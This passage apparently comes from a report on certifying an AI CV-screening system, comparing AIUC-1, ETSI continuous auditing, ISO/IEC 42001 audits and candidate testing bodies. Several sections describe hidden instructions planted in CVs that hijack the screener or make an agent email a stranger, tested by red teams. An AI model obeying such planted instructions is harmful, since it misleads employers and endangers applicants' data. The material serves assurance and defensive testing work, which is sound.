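The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, recommends a similar record in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board. AIUC's version adds open findings, an accountable owner and a status such as "restricted" or "suspended". The company also argues that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

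Publicity is often less careful. In May, AIUC's co-founder welcomed the certification of Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for auditors, by saying that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy" (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). A scheme can reduce this problem by controlling the wording of holders' advertisements and requiring a link to the full certificate.

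### The usual cycle of surveillance and recertification

Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 begins with two audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the first as a review of documents such as the scope, policies and risk methods, and the second as the full assessment. The certificate lasts three years. startiso.pages.dev's *Module 5*, part of an online course, lists surveillance audits at about 9 to 12 and 21 to 24 months, with recertification before the certificate expires.

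Between visits, the certification body relies on the holder to report changes. AACI, which certifies healthcare organisations, requires holders to notify it of changes and then reviews the nature and impact of each one (*Changes that affect the certificate*). If a holder seriously fails to meet the requirements or refuses a visit, a certification body can suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid. If the holder doesn't resolve the problem in time, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

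A yearly visit works reasonably well for company policies, which change slowly. But suppose the vendor of the CV-screening system edits its instructions every month and replaces the language model every quarter. By the time an auditor returns after 11 months, the product will have changed about 14 times. If a model introduced in the second month halved the selection rate for women, employers could use it for nine months before the auditor arrived, and an audit of the vendor's processes might still miss the problem.

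Some AI guidance already covers reassessment when a system changes, not just at fixed intervals. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for independent audits at least every 12 months and in response to significant changes. *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, a chapter of a checklist from the software security group OWASP, calls for developers to run a fixed set of safety tests on every model update.

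A vendor also can't meet its duty to report changes if it doesn't know about them, so its contract with the language model's supplier should require notice of any update.

### Changes that void earlier results

AIUC's triggers for reassessment include changes to the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions, customer population and threat environment. Each of these changes voids different results for the CV-screening system.

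| Change | Results it voids | Results that may stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model, fine-tuning or safety settings | All bias results, attack success rates and false alarm rates that depend on the model | Tests of the ordinary software, such as whether one employer can open another's files |
| New instructions to the model | Impact ratios, paired tests and hidden-instruction tests | Tests of the ordinary software |
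| New cut-off score | Selection rates and attack success rates, which the laboratory can recalculate from stored scores | The scores themselves |
| New text extractor or filter | Hidden-text attacks, false alarms and selection rates | Tests of the model on plain text |
| New tool or permission | Tests of what a hijacked agent can do, severity ratings and comparisons of the agent's actions between groups | Recommendation results, if the text sent to the model stays the same |
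| New training data or reference documents | The review of data sources, and all results for the model that uses them | Tests of the ordinary software |
| New occupation, language or country | Any claim that the bias results cover the new applicants; for a new language, the attack results too | Results for the original applicants |
| New attack technique | The claim to resist attacks of that kind | Bias results |

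Adding a tool may void more of the certificate than the vendor expects. If the developer describes the tools in each request to the model, adding a calendar tool also changes the model's input when it assesses a CV.

AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one when the holder can show what the change left unaffected. Showing this is hard for a language model, because one added sentence in its instructions can alter how it treats every CV. The laboratory can first run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 CVs. If their recommendations differ no more often than those from two runs of the old version, and the differences favour no group, the change probably had little effect on ordinary applicants. Otherwise, the laboratory should repeat the full bias test. This comparison does little to test the system's resistance to attack.

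The scheme must also specify how large a change matters. AIUC-1's guidance on change approval gives a 10% difference in evaluation performance as an example. That threshold would be too high here, since a 10% fall would lower an impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.78, below the pass mark.

### A security fix that changes selection rates

Suppose in January 2027 applicants begin to share a hidden instruction that works on release 4.2. Within a day, the vendor ships release 4.2.1, which rejects every CV containing text that a human reader can't see. The laboratory tries 600 new attacks, and all fail.

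Some disabled applicants write their CVs with software that adds invisible labels for screen readers, so the laboratory reruns the bias test on prepared CVs with comparable qualifications.

| | Applicants without a disability | Disabled applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by release 4.2 | 1,200 of 4,000 | 1,080 of 4,000 | 0.90 |
| Honest CVs the new filter rejects | 1% | 14% | |
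| Recommended by release 4.2.1 | 1,188 of 4,000 | 929 of 4,000 | 0.78 |

The fix passes the security test but fails the bias test. The average false alarm rate would not have revealed the bias, because if 5% of applicants are disabled, the filter rejects only about 1.7% of honest CVs overall.

The certificate for release 4.2 does not automatically extend to release 4.2.1, but the certification body shouldn't pressure the vendor to return to a version that applicants know how to manipulate. It can suspend the certificate and let the vendor keep the filter while recruiters read every flagged CV. As a permanent fix, the vendor could delete the invisible text and score the rest of the CV, and the laboratory would then repeat both tests. A scheme needs an emergency procedure like this, with deadlines for notice and retesting, or vendors may delay urgent fixes to protect their certificates.

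### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) proposes replacing periodic checks with repeated automated measurement. The method checks systems against requirements from other sources, so it sets no pass marks for bias or security. ETSI presents it as one way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, though the Act does not require it.

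The specification defines three roles. The auditee, normally the vendor, sets the scope, chooses the metrics and runs the measurements. The auditing party assesses the evidence. The third role is to announce the result. In a self-assessment, the vendor fills all three roles. For certification, an accredited certification body assesses the evidence and issues the certificate.

The process has six steps, numbered A0 to A5:

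1. Scoping (A0). The vendor collects the requirements from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If they conflict, the law comes first, then harmonised standards.
2. Operationalisation (A1). The vendor links each requirement to a risk, a metric and a measurement, with a stated frequency, in a file that a program can read. It must justify any threshold by the system's use and identify sources of uncertainty, including errors by AI tools that do the measuring. Interested parties approve this plan at the start and after significant changes.
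3. Evidence gathering (A2). Programs collect logs, outputs and test results on a schedule and whenever the vendor deploys a new model. Unusual data or a security alarm can also start a cycle.
4. Analysis (A3). A program compares the measurements with the thresholds and lists the deviations.
5. Reporting (A4). The program produces a report with the system's status and links to the evidence.
6. Follow-up (A5). The vendor corrects any problem, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

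One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customer support messages. The fictional developer allows personal data in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries, and scans for it every week and at each deployment. The scan finds personal data in 0.3% of them, so the system conforms. But if the scanner raised no false alarms and missed half the leaks, the true rate would be 0.6% and the system should fail.

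ETSI's other example uses the population stability index, which measures how far current data have moved from the training data:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The vendor of the CV-screening system could use the index to compare real applicants with the test sample. Suppose experienced nurses made up 50% of the sample, nurses with a few years' work 30% and new graduates 20%, but the shares among real applicants are 25%, 30% and 45%. The index is 0.173 + 0 + 0.203, or about 0.38. ETSI cites a common rule that anything above 0.25 is a major shift. The old bias result may therefore no longer hold for current applicants, though the index doesn't show that the system has become biased.

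In ETSI's example, a sales forecasting system exceeds its limit of 0.20 for three consecutive days, reaching 0.27. The program changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and records a plan to retrain the model, due eight days later.

A certification body could connect its computers to this stream of evidence and issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which it can renew or revoke automatically. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. The vendor's program could also check the conformity status of the supplier's language model, so that a problem with the model affects the vendor's assessment.

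The main weakness is that the vendor designs the measurements, so it could hide adverse impact, for example by pooling all posts into one ratio. ETSI has an outside auditor verify or formally accept the scope and metrics "where applicable". A certifier should insist on this and choose some of the measurements itself.

### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 combines a yearly audit with more frequent tests of the AI agent. According to AIUC's submission, outside auditors assess a company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the audit material and issues the certificate. Most public information about AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, which acknowledges a commercial interest in such assurance, or from firms that sell the audits.

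The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 current requirements in six areas, though not all of them apply to every agent.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; keep customers' data apart |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection; block unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Test before release; prevent harmful outputs |
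| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Approve changes; plan for failures; keep logs |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

The audit firm Schellman describes the procedure in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) and says it typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first reviews the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards for gaps and helps close them. It then attacks the agent in thousands of scenarios (Schellman, 2026) and tests it for data leaks, invented answers, unsafe tool use and harmful outputs. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard.

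Other sellers describe the auditor's part in more detail. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* lists governance, legal and technical evidence, and has the company fix weaknesses before the auditor sends its final report to AIUC. Sensiba also says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls.

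Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. They cover attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended scope, unsafe tool use, invented answers and risks that the customer defines. If a faulty update is released at a random time, the next outside test is about six weeks away on average with quarterly testing, compared with six months with yearly testing. Between outside tests, the standard relies on the company to test and approve its own changes.

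Security executive Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, since the vendor chooses the scope. Buyers should also ask whether a failed quarterly test suspends the certificate.

For the CV-screening system, AIUC-1 would be much more useful on security than on bias. Its requirements mention bias only as one kind of harmful output, alongside angry responses and offensive content, and monitoring for discriminatory patterns is an optional control. The vendor could define unequal selection rates as an additional risk and have them tested. If it didn't, it could probably get a certificate without anyone calculating an impact ratio.

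AIUC also approves the auditors, which national accreditation bodies do for ISO/IEC 42001. An audit firm can start with provisional approval while it undergoes a witness audit, in which the approving body observes its work. Sensiba started this way and announced its full approval on 4 November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026).

The certificate also helps a company obtain insurance for its agents from AIUC. zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, notes to an interview with AIUC's co-founder and a Schellman executive, links this insurance to Lloyd's of London and argues that it gives the tester a stake in the result. The argument has some force, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But this incentive applies only to losses the policy covers, and most applicants rejected by a biased agent never discover that they have a claim. AIUC's combination of roles also raises questions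 about conflicts of interest.

The AIUC-1 standard is gaining users. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, a maker of finance software, announced its certificate on 18 November 2026. A month earlier, AIUC had launched a joint offering with the American accountancy body AICPA, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

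### Continuous measurement compared with periodic audits

Continuous measurement costs more to set up but can make each later test cheap. The scheme's test for bias between women and men uses 48,000 CVs. If processing each CV cost one cent, repeating the test weekly would cost about $25,000 a year. Skilled attackers and experienced recruiters cost far more, and a program can't replace all of their work. A vendor might therefore run automated tests on every release and pay for a human red team every quarter.

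Access to the vendor's logs is a bigger obstacle. A certification body would need it constantly to check the vendor's figures, but the AI Act's limits on sharing sensitive data could prevent this. If the vendor sends only totals, the body can't tell whether they leave out applicants who would make the figures look worse. Occasionally inspecting samples on the vendor's premises would help.

A vendor can game either approach. If it knows the date of an audit, it can prepare and then take less care afterwards. Continuous measurement makes this harder, but a vendor that runs its own measurements can adjust them. It can also tune the system to the test CVs if the same ones are used repeatedly. The certification body could submit fresh CVs through an ordinary employer's account, without telling the vendor which ones they are.

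If a certificate can lapse at any time, the rule for suspending it also has to allow for random variation. Suppose the CV-screening system has a true impact ratio of 0.88 and processes 400 men and 400 women a week, recommending 30% of the men. The measured ratio would fall below 0.80 in about one week in five. A rule that suspended the certificate each time would do so around ten times a year, even though nothing had changed. If the rule required three bad weeks in a row, a false suspension would still occur in roughly a quarter of years, and a real problem would not trigger a suspension for at least three weeks.

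Automatic suspension seems best reserved for clear facts, such as the use of an unapproved version. A poor weekly ratio should trigger a proper retest within a few days, and a person should decide what follows. The yearly audit would remain, mainly to check that the vendor reports its changes and measures what it promised to.

Employers need to know in advance how a suspension would affect them. Their contracts could require the vendor to tell them on the day the certificate is suspended, and let recruiters read all the CVs themselves until the problem is resolved. The public register should also list past suspensions, so that an applicant rejected on 3 March can check whether the certificate was valid that day.

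## Which existing bodies could test and certify

The scheme for the CV-screening system still needs organisations to run it. They have to measure selection rates correctly, attack the system as a determined applicant would, and get access to the vendor's instructions, logs and earlier failures. They also need legal standing that buyers and regulators accept, enough staff to test again after each change, and no strong financial reason to pass the vendor. No existing body does well on all six, partly because the market has grown around management system certificates, which don't require anyone to test a product.

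### Standards bodies

ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI write requirements and leave the assessment to others. This separation is useful because a body that sold certificates against its own standards would earn more if the standards were easy to meet. It also means that these bodies have no testing staff and no access to vendors' systems, but they can supply the scheme with agreed methods. A joint group from CASCO and the international AI committee is responsible for the draft guidance on building AI assessment schemes. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of the German public enquiry on this draft.

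IEEE, an international association of engineers, writes standards and runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. The IEEE Standards Association presents the product certificate as a way for small and medium-sized organisations to evaluate the ethics of their AI without a large budget or a doctorate in machine learning. The vendor of the CV-screening system could probably afford it. But the scheme uses 48,000 CVs just to test for bias between women and men, and an inexpensive assessment is more likely to review the vendor's own documents and results than to repeat work on that scale. It is also unlikely to include hundreds of attacks.

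NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but as Bologa of CEPA points out, the framework has no official certification comparable to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST does test face recognition software directly. In these long-running evaluations, developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates, including differences between demographic groups. NIST has no such programme for hiring tools, but a similar arrangement would suit CV-screening software because vendors couldn't tune their products to the test CVs.

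### Certification and product-testing firms

Commercial certification firms already have auditors, laboratories and accreditation for other work. The vendor pays them, and most also sell it training or advice.

SGS, a Swiss company with 99,500 staff, advertises the widest range of relevant tests. Its *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) lists red teaming, product tests for language models and chatbots, and tests of data quality, robustness, fairness and resistance to adversarial inputs. SGS also certifies management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 and sells advice on AI risk.

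The company reports having more than 500 digital trust experts and ten accredited cybersecurity laboratories. A full test of a product like the CV-screening system might occupy four people for six weeks. At that rate, 500 experts working on nothing else for 46 weeks a year would complete fewer than 1,000 tests, and many of them presumably work on things other than AI. A scheme that requires a new test after every major change could therefore quickly use up even a large firm's capacity.

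DEKRA, a German inspection company, has concentrated on the systems for which European law may require an outside assessor. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports DEKRA's announcement that it was the first organisation officially authorised to assess sensitive biometric AI under the AI Act. That authorisation doesn't help the vendor of the CV-screening system, whose product is outside the biometric category.

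Several separate inspection companies share the name TÜV, so one company's skills are little evidence of another's. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) promotes an AI certification called TRUSTIFAI, which companies can buy now, before the law's requirements apply. In *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, the companies' German association, TÜV-Verband, and their joint AI laboratory call for independent tests of the most advanced models, a binding international framework and the development of testing expertise. An association of testing companies has an interest in more testing, but its call for expertise suggests that there are too few testers who understand advanced models.

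Intertek, UL Solutions and DNV have similar networks of laboratories and auditors. DNV's background is in ships and energy, and UL Solutions' is in electrical and fire safety. All three now also sell AI services, but a laboratory with expertise in testing electrical appliances may never have measured an impact ratio. Before signing with any of these firms, the vendor should ask for anonymised reports from an earlier bias test and an earlier attack on a language model.

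### BSI's accreditations and schemes

In January 2026 BSI, the British certification firm, became the first body that UKAS accredited under UKAS's own scheme to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also holds American and Dutch accreditations for that standard, according to its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*. All three accreditations cover management systems, so they don't show that BSI can measure bias in a product or test its security by attacking it.

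On 24 March 2026 the Dutch accreditation body gave BSI a further, temporary accreditation for the three kinds of biometric system that may need a notified body under the AI Act. BSI (2026) describes the accreditation as a clear route for developers to demonstrate compliance. Accreditation and designation are separate decisions, so a provider that needs a notified body should still check that a member state has designated its assessor.

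BSI launched three AI assurance schemes in October 2026. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) links them to growing demand for independent testing. BSI explains the biometric scheme in *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* and summarises all three in its catalogue of services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | Against what | Use for the CV-screening system |
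|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documentation, the quality management system and supporting evidence | The AI Act's requirements | None, because the system isn't biometric |
| Language models that a company has adapted | The model's performance and outputs in realistic use | "Defined, measurable criteria" for quality, safety and fitness for purpose | Could test the recommendations and written summaries |
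| Product risk management | How the company identifies, controls and manages the risks of an AI product | Recognised risk frameworks | Could review the vendor's risk analysis |

Only the language model scheme mainly tests what the product does. BSI names no published standard for it, so the vendor and BSI presumably agree on the criteria for each assessment. An employer would need to see those criteria to know whether a good result covers hidden instructions in CVs or only the accuracy of the summaries.

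Another BSI service, the AI Performance assessment, fits the bias work better. It tests algorithms and data sets to verify a vendor's claims about performance, bias and robustness. The vendor chooses which claims to make, and a narrow claim can mislead buyers just as a narrow scope can. The scheme for the CV-screening system avoids this problem by prescribing the claims, so BSI could run the same tests under the scheme's rules.

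BSI has several commercial interests in the outcome. As the UK's national standards body, it also published the British edition of the AI Act's quality management standard, as BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced. It also sells training, consultancy and compliance software. BSI says it does not provide both consultancy and certification to the same client where there may be a conflict of interest. This rule is sensible, but it leaves BSI to judge when a conflict exists.

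### Accountancy firms and the SOC 2 examination

Many business customers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, which a certified public accountant (CPA) writes after examining the vendor's controls. Licensed, independent CPAs assess an organisation's controls over its information systems against the Trust Services Criteria of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

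For the examination, the vendor describes its system and states that its controls meet the criteria. The security criteria always apply, and the vendor can add criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a type 1 examination, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a type 2 examination, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The type 2 report lists each test and any exceptions, and gives the accountant's opinion. It is not a certificate, and the vendor normally shows it only to customers and others with a reason to read it.

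AWS's *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* describes reports covering 185 of Amazon's cloud services for the 12 months to 30 September 2025. They give customers evidence about a whole year, which a one-day test can't provide, but an examination that broad has to rely heavily on shared controls and samples.

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening system requires a second employee to approve every change to its instructions to the model, and it made 12 changes during the year. The accountant checks the records, finds no approval for one change and reports an exception. If another change halved the selection rate for women but was properly approved, the report contains nothing about the harm because the control worked.

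Sensiba, an accountancy firm, acknowledges this limit in *AI Accuracy*, which explains that SOC reports focus on IT controls and that neither they nor security audits were designed to validate an AI system's accuracy or check it for bias. The firm sells an alternative called an agreed-upon procedures report, for which the client and the accountant agree on specific checks and the accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. For the CV-screening system, they could agree that the accountant will draw 4,000 records from the vendor's log and recalculate the impact ratio. The accountant would report that the ratio was 0.87 and leave the reader to decide whether that was acceptable. This would be useful for checking the vendor's monthly figures, though the vendor helps to choose the checks.

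Accountancy firms have also begun to offer certification and other AI services. Aprio (2026), which describes itself as the 20th largest business advisory and accounting firm in the United States, announced in July that the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. A year earlier, PwC (2025) launched a set of services called Assurance for AI.

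The main argument for using accountants is their independence. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, stresses the profession's objectivity and the strict licensing regime that enforces it. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* makes a similar case, based on accountants' existing standards, oversight and professional judgement. An accountant can lose their licence for signing a false report, a risk that employees of unregulated testing companies usually don't face. But accountants also face commercial pressure, and some CPAs have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that selling SOC reports fast and in high volume may reduce quality and objectivity. Accountants also don't learn to write prompt injections as part of licensing, so a firm that takes on security tests has to hire people who can.

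### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

The AICPA and AIUC's October 2026 joint offering combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, with the full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

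The combination makes sense because each covers something the other largely misses. For an agent version of the CV-screening system, the SOC 2 examination could show that only three employees can change the agent's permissions and that someone reviews those changes. AIUC's attacks could show that a hidden line in a CV makes the agent email a stranger. A customer needs both findings because an applicant could misuse the agent's permissions even if they are well managed.

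The joint offering would still leave out most of the scheme's bias requirements unless the vendor adds them. The AICPA is also taking comments on a revision of the SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), so a vendor that joins the pilot may face different criteria later.

AIUC has more commercial ties than most assessors. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million in a round led by Nat Friedman's firm NFDG, with a contribution from Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. KPMG adds that AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic and that AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. If the CV-screening system ran on an Anthropic model, an employer might reasonably ask who had tested it, though these ties don't show that any result is wrong.

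The same few organisations appear in several roles. The accountancy firm KPMG itself holds an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its AI capabilities. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which helped to develop the standard, began listing AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry in June, so buyers can check vendors' claims there. There are still few auditors, but the number is growing. Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026, and BSI and Sensiba now offer these audits too. Sensiba already sells SOC 2 examinations, ISO/IEC 42001 certification and penetration tests, so some of its staff could contribute to both halves of the joint offering.

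### CREST and the security testers

CREST is a non-profit industry body that approves companies selling penetration tests and other security services. A company applies for each service separately. CREST examines its methods, policies, protection of clients' data and staff skills, and the company accepts a code of conduct. CREST also sets examinations for individual testers. It calls its approval "accreditation", but it is not a national accreditation body such as UKAS.

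On 28 July 2026 CREST added requirements for "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing". They cover how testers use AI in their own business and in the services they deliver, though a buyer could easily take the name to mean that approved firms are good at attacking AI systems. Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, explains that the module is an optional addition to the existing penetration testing standard and doesn't affect a firm's ordinary membership. No firm had passed at the launch, but CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, expected the first within a month.

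The module addresses security providers' growing use of AI. In a CREST report from March, 76% had increased their use of AI over the past year and 69% already used it in daily service delivery. More than 100 organisations had signed CREST's voluntary charter on AI. Benson argues for the new module on the grounds that it connects to CREST's complaints and disciplinary process, so CREST can act against a firm that breaks the rules. This would matter to the vendor of the CV-screening system if an automated testing agent attacked another company's server or sent applicants' data to an unapproved AI service.

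A CREST-approved firm would be a good choice for testing the ordinary software around the model, but approval is weaker evidence that the firm can find a hidden instruction that works reliably. The certification body could give each candidate firm an old release with a known weakness and a fixed number of queries, and see which firms find the weakness. CREST-approved firms have no particular reason to know about bias, so someone else would have to rerun the bias tests after a security fix.

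### Government institutes

Government institutes can get access that commercial testers rarely have. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. When it signed the agreements, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

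These arrangements do not make CAISI a general certifier. They concern advanced models and national security, while the CV-screening system is a finished product that mainly puts job applicants at risk. The developers agreed to take part, and the findings are meant to lead to voluntary improvements, not a public pass or fail. An employer might never see the results of a classified test. Forty evaluations are also few compared with the number of AI products on sale.

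The UK's AI Security Institute has similar limits. It is a research organisation inside a government department, it relies on developers' cooperation to test advanced models, and it has no regulatory powers. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute could still help certifiers indirectly through its published research and Inspect, its free program for evaluating language models.

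Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own AI safety and security institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the institute's scope as unsettled and considers pay and flexibility in discussing whether it should be a limited company. Pay matters for any public testing body because people who can find vulnerabilities in a language model can usually earn more at the company that built it.

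Governments can also write criteria and let private auditors apply them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also called BSI, but unrelated to the British firm) publishes a *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*. The catalogue covers security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias over the whole life of a service. Few other documents give auditors criteria for both security and bias. The catalogue applies to cloud services that use machine learning, so the vendor could use it if it hosts the CV-screening system for its customers.

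The same office published a draft of a broader audit framework, A5, in July 2026. The framework is for providers and operators of AI systems and those who oversee them, with comments due by 31 August, according to *A5* (2026) from the German security firm usd. A government catalogue gives auditors a common starting point that doesn't depend on a vendor's preferences, but the quality of the result still depends on the auditor.

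### Specialist evaluators and university groups

Small specialist teams can build tests that a general certifier would lack the knowledge or incentive to create. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), who work for Bundesdruckerei, a company that produces identity documents for the German state, evaluated 39 language models for use in German public administration. They built their own benchmark, MÖVE, because most existing ones are in English, draw their content from the United States and measure only how well a model performs its tasks. Choosing a model from an English benchmark would have been risky for a German office. MÖVE's tasks include summarising and answering questions.

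The CV-screening system has the same problem in French. A general laboratory might translate English CVs and miss the difference between "ingénieur" and "ingénieure", which caused the vendor's failure with French engineering posts. A group that studies recruitment in France would be much more likely to include both forms.

University groups can also publish a whole test so that anyone can repeat it. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, translated the AI Act's broad requirements into measurable technical ones for language models. They released their benchmarks, COMPL-AI, as open-source software. A vendor can see how the researchers turned a legal requirement into a test and dispute their reading of it, which isn't possible when a firm and its client agree on the criteria privately. But vendors can also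 train their models on the test, and COMPL-AI evaluates a language model, not a finished product like the CV-screening system.

Researchers also sometimes get data from many employers at once, as they did in the pymetrics study. They could publish uncomfortable results because the employers weren't paying them for a certificate.

University groups have little reason to return every quarter to test a minor release. Their members move on when funding ends, and few groups have the accreditation or insurance that a certifier expects from a laboratory. Commercial specialists such as Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits, are easier to hire repeatedly, but the vendors they audit pay them.

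### How the candidates compare

The ratings in the table are judgements about how well each candidate could serve the scheme for the CV-screening system.

| Candidate | Bias testing | Security testing | Access to systems | Legal standing | Capacity | Commercial ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI | Methods only | Methods only | None | Strong for harmonised standards | No testing staff | Companies pay many of the experts |
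| IEEE CertifAIEd | Some, through criteria on algorithmic bias | Little | What the vendor provides | Voluntary scheme | Suits smaller vendors | Sells certificates against its own criteria |
| BSI | Verifies vendors' claims | Some | By contract | Accredited for management systems and, temporarily, biometrics | Large | Vendor pays; also sells consultancy and training |
| SGS | Offers fairness tests | Red teaming and ten laboratories | By contract | Accredited for management systems | Large | Vendor pays; also sells advice |
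| DEKRA and the TÜV companies | Varies by company | Varies by company | By contract | Strongest for DEKRA, in biometrics | Large for ordinary products | Vendor pays |
| Accountancy firms | Can recalculate figures | Good on controls; less so on attacks | Good access to records | Licensed profession | Large | Client pays; many also sell advice |
| AIUC | Only if the vendor adds it | Good for agents | Repeated access every quarter | Private scheme | Growing | Also insures agents |
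| CREST-approved firms | None expected | Good for software; varies for AI | By contract, during the test | Industry approval | Many firms | Vendor pays |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Not their focus | Strong for advanced models | Unreleased models, by agreement | Government bodies without a certifying role | Small | No fees from product vendors; depend on developers' goodwill |
| Specialists and universities | Often the best for one language or occupation | Strong in some groups | Depends on each agreement | Usually none | Small | Vary; some sell audits |

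The organisations with the strongest legal standing mostly earned it for auditing processes or assessing biometric systems, and the people best able to test a hiring product for bias often have no formal standing. A vendor that chose its assessor by reputation alone could easily end up with an impressive certificate based on a weak test. SGS, DEKRA, Schellman, PwC and AIUC have each claimed to be first in some part of their work, but that claim is not evidence of skill.

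The AI Act leaves assessment of the CV-screening system to its vendor, so a tester's legal standing matters less for that system than for a face recognition product. The scheme's owner can choose testers mainly for their skill and require accreditation where it exists. A provider of biometric software may have to start with the short list of bodies that a member state has designated, then check whether they can do the tests.

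### One certifier

The simplest arrangement is for one firm to plan the tests, run them and issue the certificate. SGS is the most obvious candidate for the CV-screening system, because it already offers fairness tests and red teaming.

This arrangement works best in an emergency. When release 4.2.1 blocked hidden text and also rejected disabled applicants, one team could have seen both results within days. The vendor also signs only one contract and one confidentiality agreement, and has only one organisation to hold responsible if the work is late.

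The main risk is that the firm is weak in one area and nobody outside it notices. If its red team is excellent but its bias testers have never worked with French CVs, its certificate looks the same as one from a firm that is good at both. The firm also has an incentive to use its own staff when an outside specialist would do better, because it then keeps the whole fee. The scheme's owner could reduce this risk by having another laboratory repeat a small, random part of each test.

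### A certifier that subcontracts to laboratories

A certification body can instead hire a laboratory for each kind of test and keep the planning, review and certification decision for itself. For the CV-screening system, BSI could hire a specialist in recruitment data to measure impact ratios and a CREST-approved firm with experience of language models to attack the product. An accountancy firm could check the vendor's logs. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certification body remains responsible for the work it outsources, so it needs staff who understand the tests well enough to reject a bad one.

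Coordination is harder because the two laboratories' results have to apply to the same release. Suppose the bias tests take four weeks and the security tests five, and both start on the same day. If the security laboratory reports a failure at the end and the vendor needs two weeks to fix it, both laboratories have to test the new release from the start, and the whole process takes 12 weeks.

The certifier could first ask the security laboratory for a one-week trial attack. If the trial finds a weakness, the vendor repairs it before the main tests, and the whole process takes eight weeks. If there is no weakness, the trial adds a week to the original five. On average, the trial saves time if more than one product in five has a weakness that the trial would catch and that would otherwise make the product fail the main tests. That rate seems likely among products that nobody has tested before,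 since hidden instructions have got past so many defences.

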